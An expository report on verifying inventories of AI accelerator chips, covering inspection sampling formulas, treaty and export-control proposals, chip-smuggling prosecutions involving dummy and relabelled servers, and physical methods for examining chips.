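*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce limits on training large AI models. Every chip would run special firmware, the low-level software that controls it. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware would record a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep records of each training run so inspectors could match the fingerprint to the run that produced it.

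Inspectors would draw a random sample from a register of the owner's chips and check each one in three steps:

1. They compare its serial number with the one they asked for, which confirms that the owner still has the chip.
2. They read the fingerprints and compare them with the training runs the owner reported.
3. They look for signs that someone has physically tampered with the logging.

The third step is necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be almost impossible to hide. Inspectors could visit the data center, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. Owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings might prefer the second option.

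The sample size depends on how many chips a prohibited run would occupy:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of Tm days, and p is the required detection probability. The owner has C chips, where a is the number of FLOP each chip performs per day and f is the number of fingerprints it records per day. The prohibited run takes H FLOP and lasts T days.

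This is close to the IAEA's calculation. H/(aT) is the number of chips the run occupies, so it corresponds to D, and C corresponds to N. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip has recorded at least one fingerprint during the period. It acts as an identification probability, and is 95% for one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a prohibited run of about 10^25 FLOP. If the run lasts a year, it occupies 314 chips. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must check 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. The IAEA's simple formula gives 731, and the difference is mostly due to chips that have no fingerprint. If the owner finishes the run in 30 days, it occupies about 3,800 chips, and one monthly sample of 63 again has about a 90% chance of detecting it.

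Shavit gives these annual sample sizes for runs lasting a year:

| Size of the run | Chips occupied | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | All owners have 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The last column matters because several owners could each contribute a few chips to one run, especially if their government told them to. Shavit therefore treats all the chips in the world as one pool. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. Assuming each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or four or five per working day, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

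The calculation guarantees detection at the stated probability only for runs at least twice as large as H, because fingerprints from the first half of such a run look like those of a permitted one. Inspectors can compensate by halving H. A more serious problem is that the plan needs firmware and security features that many existing chips lack. Shavit also expects that some chips would have to be exempt, since nobody can reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Inspectors could check only the serial numbers of chips without the firmware.

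### Baker's inspections and their cost

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* treats the inventory as a separate problem and proposes different inspections for different kinds of cheating. In a "diversion detection inspection", inspectors name a random sample of serial numbers, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is there.

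An operator could try to explain every missing chip by claiming that it had just been shipped elsewhere. To prevent this, Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after receiving it.

In an "undeclared item inspection", inspectors look for chips that aren't on the list. They count the chips in the server rooms, read the serial numbers on some of them and search rooms that supposedly contain none. Meanwhile, colleagues watch the exits so nobody can carry chips away ahead of the search. Baker also proposes separate checks for tampering and for the destruction of old chips.

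Baker doesn't estimate the cost in dollars. Instead, the study compares the burden of chip inspections with what states already accept from the IAEA:

| Measure | Nuclear inspections | Chip inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 2,900 inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centers of all kinds |
| Items examined per year | about 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| World economic output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

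Even the nuclear figures are partly guesses. Of the 165,000 items, 25,000 are seals, a number the IAEA reported. Baker gets the other 140,000 by assuming that inspectors examine 250 items at each of 560 facilities. He also estimates lost output by assuming that checking one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Baker warns that these are rough approximations and not robust predictions.

The number of chips to examine comes from a formula much like Shavit's:

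n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

F is the number of times a year that inspectors draw a sample. Baker assumes one sample a year, a 90% detection probability, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Baker also assumes a deliberately pessimistic total of 2.5 billion chips to sample from, more than 100 times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count.

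Using their count as N in the IAEA's formula shows how much depends on the goal amount. The last column uses Shavit's assumption of 1,000 checks per inspector:

| Missing chips to detect | Chips to check per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 47 |
| 100 | 460,000 | 460 |
| 16 | 2.7 million | 2,700 |

With today's stock of chips, 580,000 checks a year, the top of Baker's range, could detect the loss of about 80 chips anywhere in the world. This is encouraging for sampling, but it assumes a complete register and a test that never fails. Small samples would also cost more per chip, because inspectors might travel to a distant site to check only a handful. Five inspectors would probably not be enough for 4,700 chips spread over hundreds of buildings.

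### Designs without a sample size

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect secret data centers and prohibited training runs. In the data-center inspections they propose, inspectors would record the chips' identifiers and match them against the declared inventory. They would also check that the operator uses only approved models and that the site's total computing power stays below an agreed limit. Wasil and colleagues don't say whether inspectors would check every chip or a sample, and give no detection probability. They note that an operator could conceal hardware or doctor the logs.

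One precedent cited for chip inspections is New START, a nuclear arms treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year to count things such as the warheads on a missile. This shows that rivals can agree to let each other count sensitive hardware. The treaty is less useful as a guide to how many chips to check, because inspectors can count every warhead on one missile, but a data center may have 100,000 chips.

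Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report where their AI chips are, count them and enter them in a registry. Inspectors would then visit the sites and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. Scher and Thiergart don't say how large the sample should be. If routine visits were too infrequent to catch an operator who moved chips between visits, they would add security cameras and controls on what leaves the building.

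Cameras would serve much the same purpose for chips as they do for spent fuel. Scher and Thiergart consider the registry and inspections technically feasible immediately. They wrote in 2024 that it would be at least two years before chips could securely report their own locations. They expect the first count to be the hard part, since millions of chips were already in use and, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally.

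Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states would have 120 days to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with the links between them. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

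This would give inspectors a good list to sample from, and the transfer rule would keep it accurate between updates. But the article on the register doesn't specify how many chips inspectors should check. To detect the loss of as few as 16 chips from the world's stock, they would have to check about one chip in seven every year, so sampling would save little effort. The treaty would also give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least initially, to verify what the operator uses them for. With that much access, they might find it simpler to count every chip and then monitor the exits.

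### Recalling chips by serial number

Chips could be sent in for inspection instead of being inspected on site. To enforce US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose *random return requests*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, would keep a registry of exported chips and pick serial numbers at random. The owner of a selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check it and send it back. A missing or late chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit.

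The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the permitted country. A chip in a neighbouring country might still arrive in time, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier such as DHL or FedEx. They also warn that an owner might send a replica, or another chip with the right serial number attached. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

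Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would hardly disturb the owners, because data centers already replace broken chips and the requests would add only a small fraction to those replacements. Operators at an American supercomputing center physically replaced about 0.45% of their 1,056 Nvidia chips a year.

How much burden the recalls would add depends on the size of the pool being sampled. The proposal doesn't specify how many chips BIS should recall, but the number can be estimated with the sampling formula. For a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of the chips are missing from a data center with 10,000, BIS would have to recall 296, while the data center would replace only about 45 broken chips in a year. If BIS treated 500,000 exported chips as one pool, it would have to recall 300 for the same chance of detecting that 1% are missing, compared with about 2,250 ordinary replacements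 a year. The method therefore seems to add little burden when used to detect large-scale smuggling across a region, but not when used to verify a single site.

Late parcels would also cause false alarms. If couriers delivered 1% of honest returns late, 300 requests would produce about three such alarms. Some chips are harder to send than others. In Nvidia's rack-sized systems, an owner might have to ship a whole tray to return one chip.

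Avellar and Grunewald propose on-site inspections for which the company would submit its inventory and a map of the racks in advance. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample, test whether the equipment works and examine the labels. If they needed stronger confirmation, they could request an attestation from a powered-on chip. The inspectors could come from BIS or from private auditing firms that BIS accredits, although no such accreditation exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections "effective but labor-intensive and costly" and would mostly reserve them for high-risk exports.

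An auditor could also direct an inspection by video. An employee would carry a camera through the data center, open the racks the auditor chose and show the serial numbers of randomly selected chips. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, to make it harder to substitute a recorded or AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as less effective than visits.

### How closely to follow the IAEA

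These proposals draw different lessons from nuclear inspections. Shavit presents the IAEA as evidence that countries will accept inspections of a technology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Baker reviews several kinds of nuclear treaty and concludes that the main difficulties with chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, but only if developers first find ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets and states start with a limited system that they can expand. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

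The nuclear record can't show whether a sampling plan designed for a 90% detection probability would achieve it against a government. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to take safeguarded material but never did. Perhaps the inspections deterred them and others, or perhaps secret facilities looked like a better option.

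The record is worse for secret facilities. The IAEA has investigated such sites in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, the UN Security Council gave it special powers after the Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald take the agency's earlier failure in Iraq as a warning, and want a system that combines chip inspections with other information.

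Proposals also differ on who should inspect. Scher and colleagues borrow some of the IAEA's structure for their draft treaty, but the United States and China would each have a veto on its executive council. The two countries would also verify compliance independently, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. The draft adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's *challenge inspections*, which a member can request at a suspicious site. Wasil and colleagues also recommend these.

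The amount of sampling depends on which institution does the inspecting. If the United States doesn't trust China's inspectors, the American sample in China has to reach the required detection probability by itself. In other countries, both powers might want their own samples, which would take twice the work of sampling by a single trusted agency. But an operator would then have to deceive two inspectorates that don't share their plans.

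### Chip checks in law

According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centers approved under a US export programme called Data Center Validated End User already have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. For other buyers, BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips went to a customer over time, not how many it has now. If an inspector used them as the inventory list, chips that the owner had legitimately sold or scrapped would appear to be missing.

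Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version didn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Department accept some existing business practices as sufficient.

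The committee's text would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. These are only one of about four options the Commerce Department could choose from, so it could satisfy the law with location signals and without inspecting any chips in person. The text calls for "reliable verification" of whether anyone has diverted a chip, but the quoted passage doesn't specify how reliable it has to be.

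Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. A company could also bring diverted chips back for the visit. Returning 1,000 chips would mean moving 125 ordinary eight-chip servers, which seems manageable with a few weeks' warning. A random sample drawn on the day wouldn't detect the diversion, since every chip on the list would be there.

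The chip industry has mostly objected to the tracking requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. It has since announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits.

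Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill with minimal changes, but Congress still had to pass the package. The Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so if that deadline survived and the Act became law in December, chip checks might not begin until the end of 2027.

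## Case reports: missing, dummy and relabelled hardware

No inspectorate checks declared inventories of AI chips yet, so the best public evidence of how people cheat comes from smuggling prosecutions. Smugglers who get advanced accelerators into China without the required US licence have to persuade manufacturers, customs officers and sometimes auditors that the chips are somewhere else.

Prosecutors made public seven schemes in 2025 and 2026 that are clear enough to classify. In most, the chips were missing from the place given in the paperwork. In one, the smugglers allegedly put dummies there, and in another they allegedly relabelled the chips. None is known to have involved substituting a weaker accelerator for a stronger one. These accounts come mainly from prosecutors, so they are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

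### Dummy servers in a warehouse

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its co-founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say it sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

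As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and started audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In August 2025, they inspected a warehouse that the buyer had rented. They counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas.

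If these were meant to be ordinary eight-chip servers, the count covered almost 17,000 accelerators. That many H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks, again assuming 40% of peak speed. The number of servers that reached China is less certain. The Justice Department describes thousands of dummies, but an FBI official quoted in the same announcement speaks of "hundreds of servers" diverted.

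The Commerce Department made its own check in December 2025, a post-shipment verification, which is a visit to confirm that exported goods have arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker put serial-number labels on some of the same dummies to prepare for the visit. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations, but the Justice Department didn't explain in its announcement how investigators got the recording or what first made them suspicious.

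Counting could not have exposed the dummies, since they were there to make the count come out right. Reading the serial numbers would probably have failed too, if the labels showed the numbers the inspector expected. A functional test would have exposed them, because a non-working replica can't run a calculation.

Inspectors wouldn't have needed many such tests. If half of the 2,107 servers were dummies, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one. If only 100 were dummies, inspectors would have had to test 63 servers for a 95% chance. But servers boxed up in a warehouse have no suitable power supply or cooling, so inspectors would have had to take the selected ones somewhere else or open them and examine the parts.

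The alleged scheme also undermined assumptions behind the sampling formula. According to Nonproarchive, Chang worked with the buyer's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data-center space. A sample isn't random if the host decides which boxes an inspector may open. If the inspector is complicit, the identification probability is close to zero whatever test he uses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies submit the names and credentials of their representatives before a visit, so that inspectors can check them on arrival. This would make impersonation harder but wouldn't help against a corrupt auditor.

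Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026. The four counts include conspiracy to defraud the United States and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea supports the general account but doesn't by itself establish details such as the number of dummies. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang is still a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused men deceived the company.

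### Chips that weren't where the paperwork put them

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, in the first conviction in a case of this kind. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*), Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory.

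Hsu operated from a vacant office suite near Houston, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He had acknowledged in writing that the chips couldn't leave the United States without a licence, but his first shipment went to Singapore in November 2024, with papers describing it as "Computer Servers". It then went to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

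An inspector would have needed no instruments to find this defect, because anyone who went to the company's office to count its accelerators would have found an empty suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the shipping papers also described the goods as adapter modules and adapter cards. A customs officer would therefore have had to open a box and recognise what was inside.

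A Taiwanese case shows that chips can go missing even when the supplier requires a site inspection. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Taiwanese prosecutors told Focus Taiwan that Nvidia accepted only approved buyers, prohibited resale and required a site inspection for orders of more than eight servers. The defendants allegedly said the servers were for a telecommunications company's site and concealed that the site didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for them.

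In this case, inspectors could have used the power supply as a simple attributes test. An eight-chip B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. A site without that capacity can't be running the declared inventory, and an inspector can check the capacity from the electrical equipment without opening a rack.

A count after delivery would also have exposed the loss. Even if the other 56 servers were all at the declared site, an inspector who asked to see four servers, chosen at random by serial number, would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one that was missing. The site inspection for the order couldn't replace a later visit to check that the servers were there, because the alleged fraud began before they arrived.

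Two American cases are similar, though fewer details are available. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. EconoTimes reports that the supposed buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. In Los Angeles, prosecutors described shipments declared for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so the papers appeared valid when the goods left. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require a licence for both countries, and for Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

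A count at the declared destination would have exposed either scheme if inspectors had come after the chips had moved on and before anyone could bring them back. Checking a sample at the American port would have revealed nothing in the Los Angeles case, because the boxes contained the real chips they were supposed to contain.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says the buyers failed its customer checks and received no GPUs from it. Those checks stopped the scheme, so there was apparently no inventory to inspect.

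### Accelerators labelled as adapters

Two affidavits by Commerce Department agents describe a network that allegedly hid chips by changing their labels. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) accuses Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in New York. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) makes related allegations against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. Both complaints trace the network back to November 2023.

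Buyers in the United States allegedly obtained A100s, H100s and H200s by claiming the chips were for American customers or customers in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at several warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently a made-up company. The Wire China reports that they also covered barcodes. The export filings described the goods as adapters or contactor controllers.

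Investigators got a tip on 10 May 2025 about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, visited the warehouse and saw people changing the labels. Agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News. An employee of the logistics company that leased the warehouse had told them that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. He also said his firm's orders usually listed only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions.

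Counting and weighing the pallets would therefore have revealed no discrepancy. An inspector with only the export papers would have had no Nvidia serial numbers to look for, but one who checked the chips' serial numbers against a register of accelerators could have found that they weren't with the customers who had supposedly bought them.

A functional test would have identified them as accelerators, because the alleged smugglers changed only the labels. Their customers apparently wanted to check the quality of the chips themselves. Fox alleges that the intended recipients, who thought the undercover agent had stolen the shipment, offered $1 million to get it back but insisted on an inspection first. Yuan and others then arranged for six people to examine the goods.

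Fake labels can also attract attention. Fox alleges that Yuan told an employee not to use fake labels on a separate batch of chips because the labels might cause problems. The employee removed Nvidia's labels and did not replace them. An inspector might notice the bare surface, but that would only be a reason to look more closely.

### The cases by defect class

The class of a defect depends on which declaration an inspector uses. The table is based on the declared place of use, except in the relabelling case, where the export filing is the clearest declaration. Each answer assumes the inspector reached the right place at the right time.

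| Case | Class | Would a count reveal it? | Would serial-number labels? | Would a functional test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Gross: dummies | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Hsu and Hao Global | Gross: missing | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Taiwan, 130 servers | Gross: missing | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Florida | Gross: missing | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Los Angeles | Gross: missing | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
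| SANDKYAN labels | Better than declared | No | Only with a register of accelerators | Yes |
| Thailand | No known defect | Nothing to count | Nothing to read | Nothing to test |

The table shows five gross defects, one case of hardware better than declared, and no partial or bias defects. These counts could differ slightly. The SANDKYAN chips were also missing from their supposed customers, which would make a sixth gross defect. O'Neill alleges that the same Hong Kong logistics company helped to pay for chips bought by an unnamed Houston company whose dealings closely match Hsu's, so those two cases could count as one. The table leaves out a further arrest in California over $300 million worth of servers, because Tom's Hardware mentions it without describing how the servers were declared.

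These cases are weak evidence that inspectors mostly need to count. The dummies appeared in the one case where auditors are known to have come to count the servers. Elsewhere, the smugglers apparently had no reason to replace the missing chips with anything. If counting became routine, dummies would probably become more common. If inspectors also switched the servers on, an operator would need working substitutes, and cheaper accelerators would be the obvious choice. Partial defects may be absent from these cases simply because nobody has yet had to buy such substitutes.

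Fraud involving consumer graphics cards suggests what such a substitution might look like. Sellers have altered old cards to report themselves as newer, faster models. Counting the cards or using software that only reads the model name wouldn't reveal this, but a speed test often would. The victims are typically people buying a card for a home computer, so these frauds show that a card can misreport its model, but not that anyone has fooled a data-center inspector this way. The count above excludes these frauds.

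### Cheating that nobody found

The seven cases include only schemes that somebody discovered, and some kinds of cheating are much easier to discover than others. Suppose there had been 50 schemes with missing or dummy chips and 50 with weaker substitutes. If investigators had a 10% chance of discovering each scheme of the first kind and a 1% chance of discovering each of the second, they would find about five cases of missing or dummy chips, and there would be a 61% chance that they found no substitutes. The record would then look much like the real one, even though the two kinds of cheating were equally common.

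Prosecutions also depend on where investigators look. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Commerce Department made about 1,000 checks on buyers in 2021 across all controlled goods, about 900 of them post-shipment verifications. None of the seven cases is known to have begun with a random sample of chips. The SANDKYAN case began with a tip, and the most striking evidence in the Supermicro case came from a camera.

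The cases therefore can't supply the identification probability that a sampling plan needs, because estimating it requires knowing how often auditors who examined a false item failed to recognise it as false. The August 2025 warehouse audit seems to be one such failure, but a single audit is weak evidence of how often others would fail, especially if someone had arranged for a friendly auditor.

Estimates of the scale of smuggling can also become outdated quickly. In October 2023, CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year, and warned that a determined effort could move thousands to tens of thousands a year. If the Supermicro allegations are true, a single scheme was moving chips on that larger scale by 2025. The buyer allegedly received $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of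 the server, they would have held about 10,000 accelerators.

Most of the people in these cases seem to have been motivated by money. CNAS judged in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs did more of the smuggling than state-backed networks. That may have changed, and the prosecutors in Hsu's case didn't speculate about whether a foreign government was involved. A smuggler usually has to fool a supplier or a visiting auditor only briefly, but a government could control the building, the staff and the inspectors' visas, and could give its engineers months to prepare convincing substitutes.

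Most of the smugglers had to pretend that chips were still in place, but a government facing a cap on computing power would want to hide chips it had. The closest parallels are Hsu's shipping papers and the alleged SANDKYAN filings, which described accelerators as adapters, but those chips were being shipped out of the country, not running in a data center.

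## Physical examination of chips

An inspector who took apart one of the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case and looked at the chips would have been much more likely to recognise it as a dummy than one who only counted servers and read labels. Physical examination doesn't rely on software that the operator runs, and it works on unpowered hardware, such as boxed servers in a warehouse. Its main weakness is that manufacturers often sell the same silicon as several models, so a chip with most of its speed disabled can look just like a full-speed one.

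The *die* is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The *package* holds the die and, in accelerators like the H100, several stacks of memory beside it. The manufacturer solders the package to a small board, which either plugs into the server or forms part of a card.

This table lists the methods roughly from cheapest to costliest. The times are rough estimates, not published measurements, and assume that someone has already taken the chip out of the server:

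| Method | What it can distinguish | Time per chip | Does the chip survive? | Secrets it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and serial number | Wrong or altered markings | A minute | Yes | What the operator bought |
| Board layout | Another product family, or a crude dummy | Minutes | Yes | Few |
| Package size and memory stacks | Another die or package | Half an hour, with cleaning | Yes, with care | Few |
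| Weight | A crude dummy | A minute | Yes | None |
| Infrared imaging | Another die | Up to an hour | Yes | Position of large circuit blocks |
| X-ray imaging | Missing die, wrong internal wiring | Minutes, or hours for a 3D scan | Usually | Design of the package |
| Acoustic microscopy | Layers that have come apart | Up to an hour | Usually, but it gets wet | Design of the package |
| Opening the package | Markings and circuits on the die | Days for the die, months or more for the circuits | No | The circuit design |

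### What is visible from outside

A chip's label is the easiest feature to check and to fake. *PDNPulse* (2022), a study of altered circuit boards, notes that someone can remove a chip's markings or hide them under a metal shield. Laboratories therefore look for *ghost markings*, the faint remains of an earlier label. SAE International's visual inspection standard, *SAE AS6171/2A*, has separate tests for new markings and resurfaced packages. It also covers weighing and measuring the chip and examining its surface texture under an electron microscope.

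The board shows which family a chip belongs to. The L20, one of the weaker accelerators that Nvidia made for China, has memory chips on the board around the processor, whereas the H100 has its memory inside the processor package. An inspector with a photograph of a genuine H100 could tell the two apart in seconds. But Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* lists the same eight-chip board format for the H20 and the H100, so an inspector couldn't use the format to distinguish those two.

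Before an inspector can measure the package or the die, somebody has to take off the heat sink and wipe away the thermal paste. The H100's die has an area of 814 mm², according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. A die from another family would usually be a different size.

An inspector might count six memory stacks on both the H100 and the H20, although the H100 has only five. The H100's stacks hold 16 GB each, for a total of 80 GB, so the H20's 96 GB presumably fills six. Photographs of the H100 show six blocks around the die, but the sixth is apparently a blank piece of silicon that supports the package.

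Weighing can't distinguish a real chip from a dummy with metal added to match its weight, just as it can't distinguish uranium from the same weight of sand in a uranium store. It also can't distinguish similar models, because an extra memory stack adds well under a gram to a chip that, with its board and heat sink, can weigh more than a kilogram.

### Looking inside without opening the chip

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used this to photograph chips through the back with slightly modified digital cameras and a light source at a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres. The chip can stay on its circuit board. The method might suit accelerators, since manufacturers usually mount large processors face down, with the back towards the heat sink.

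The images show features down to about a micron, or a thousandth of a millimetre. The wires and transistors in an H100 are far smaller, but an inspector could compare the pattern of large circuit blocks with an image of a genuine die. Someone would first have to test whether the method works on a die as large and dense as the H100's.

X-rays show mainly the metal inside a package, such as solder and wires, because metal absorbs them much more strongly than silicon does. They can reveal a package that has no die or has the wrong connections. They might also show whether the sixth memory block is a real stack, which contains thousands of vertical metal connections, or a blank piece of silicon, which has none.

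Automated X-ray inspection is difficult even in a factory. *CXR-AD* (2025), which presents a set of X-ray images for finding production defects in semiconductor components, describes the images as dark and low in contrast. An accelerator's package and board contain many layers of copper, which overlap in a flat image, so inspectors might need a slower three-dimensional scan.

Acoustic microscopy makes an image of a chip from ultrasound echoes. A transducer sends a pulse through a lens that focuses it on the chip, and the chip reflects part of the pulse (*A Survey of Detection Methods for Die Attachment and Wire Bonding Defects*, 2022). The sound has to travel through a coupling medium, usually water, so the chip has to be clean and dry before it goes back into service.

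Gaps between a chip's layers reflect sound strongly. These gaps may form when someone heats a chip to remove it from an old board, so acoustic imaging is useful for finding recycled parts. It is less useful for an inventory check, because a reused H100 still matches a declaration that lists it as an H100.

### Opening the package

To see the circuits themselves, a laboratory has to destroy the chip. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 publications on reconstructing circuits from finished hardware. For a chip, the process usually goes as follows:

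1. Technicians dissolve a plastic package with acid, or mill off a metal lid.
2. They often cut one chip in half to learn how thick its layers are.
3. They strip another chip layer by layer, keeping the surface flat, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope in small overlapping tiles.
4. Software joins the tiles, aligns the layers, identifies the wires and transistors, and works out how they connect.

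An inspector who only wants to identify the die in the package can stop after the first step and compare that die with a reference die. Reconstructing the circuits takes equipment worth millions of dollars. It also takes several identical chips, because a mistake in removing a layer cannot be undone.

Published research lags far behind the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and belongs to the 5 nm manufacturing generation. Of the 40 publications that stated which generation they worked on, most covered the 180 nm to 28 nm generations, introduced between 1999 and 2010, and only four covered 22 nm or below. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify current generations, though intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories may be able to do more than they publish.

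The size of the die alone makes imaging slow. If each microscope image covered a square of 10 by 10 microns and took ten seconds, one layer of the H100's die would need about 8 million images, which would take a single microscope more than two and a half years.

Full imaging would also expose the chip designer's secrets. An operator might let inspectors destroy an H100, but it can't permit them to copy Nvidia's design. Karadağ and colleagues report that intellectual property restrictions already keep most real chip images out of publications, so inspectors would probably need Nvidia's help even to get reference images.

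### How the electronics industry tests suspect parts

Manufacturers of aircraft and weapons sometimes need parts they can get only from a broker. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the AS6171 standard for testing such parts. Azarian (2022), who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, describes how it works in *SAE AS6171*.

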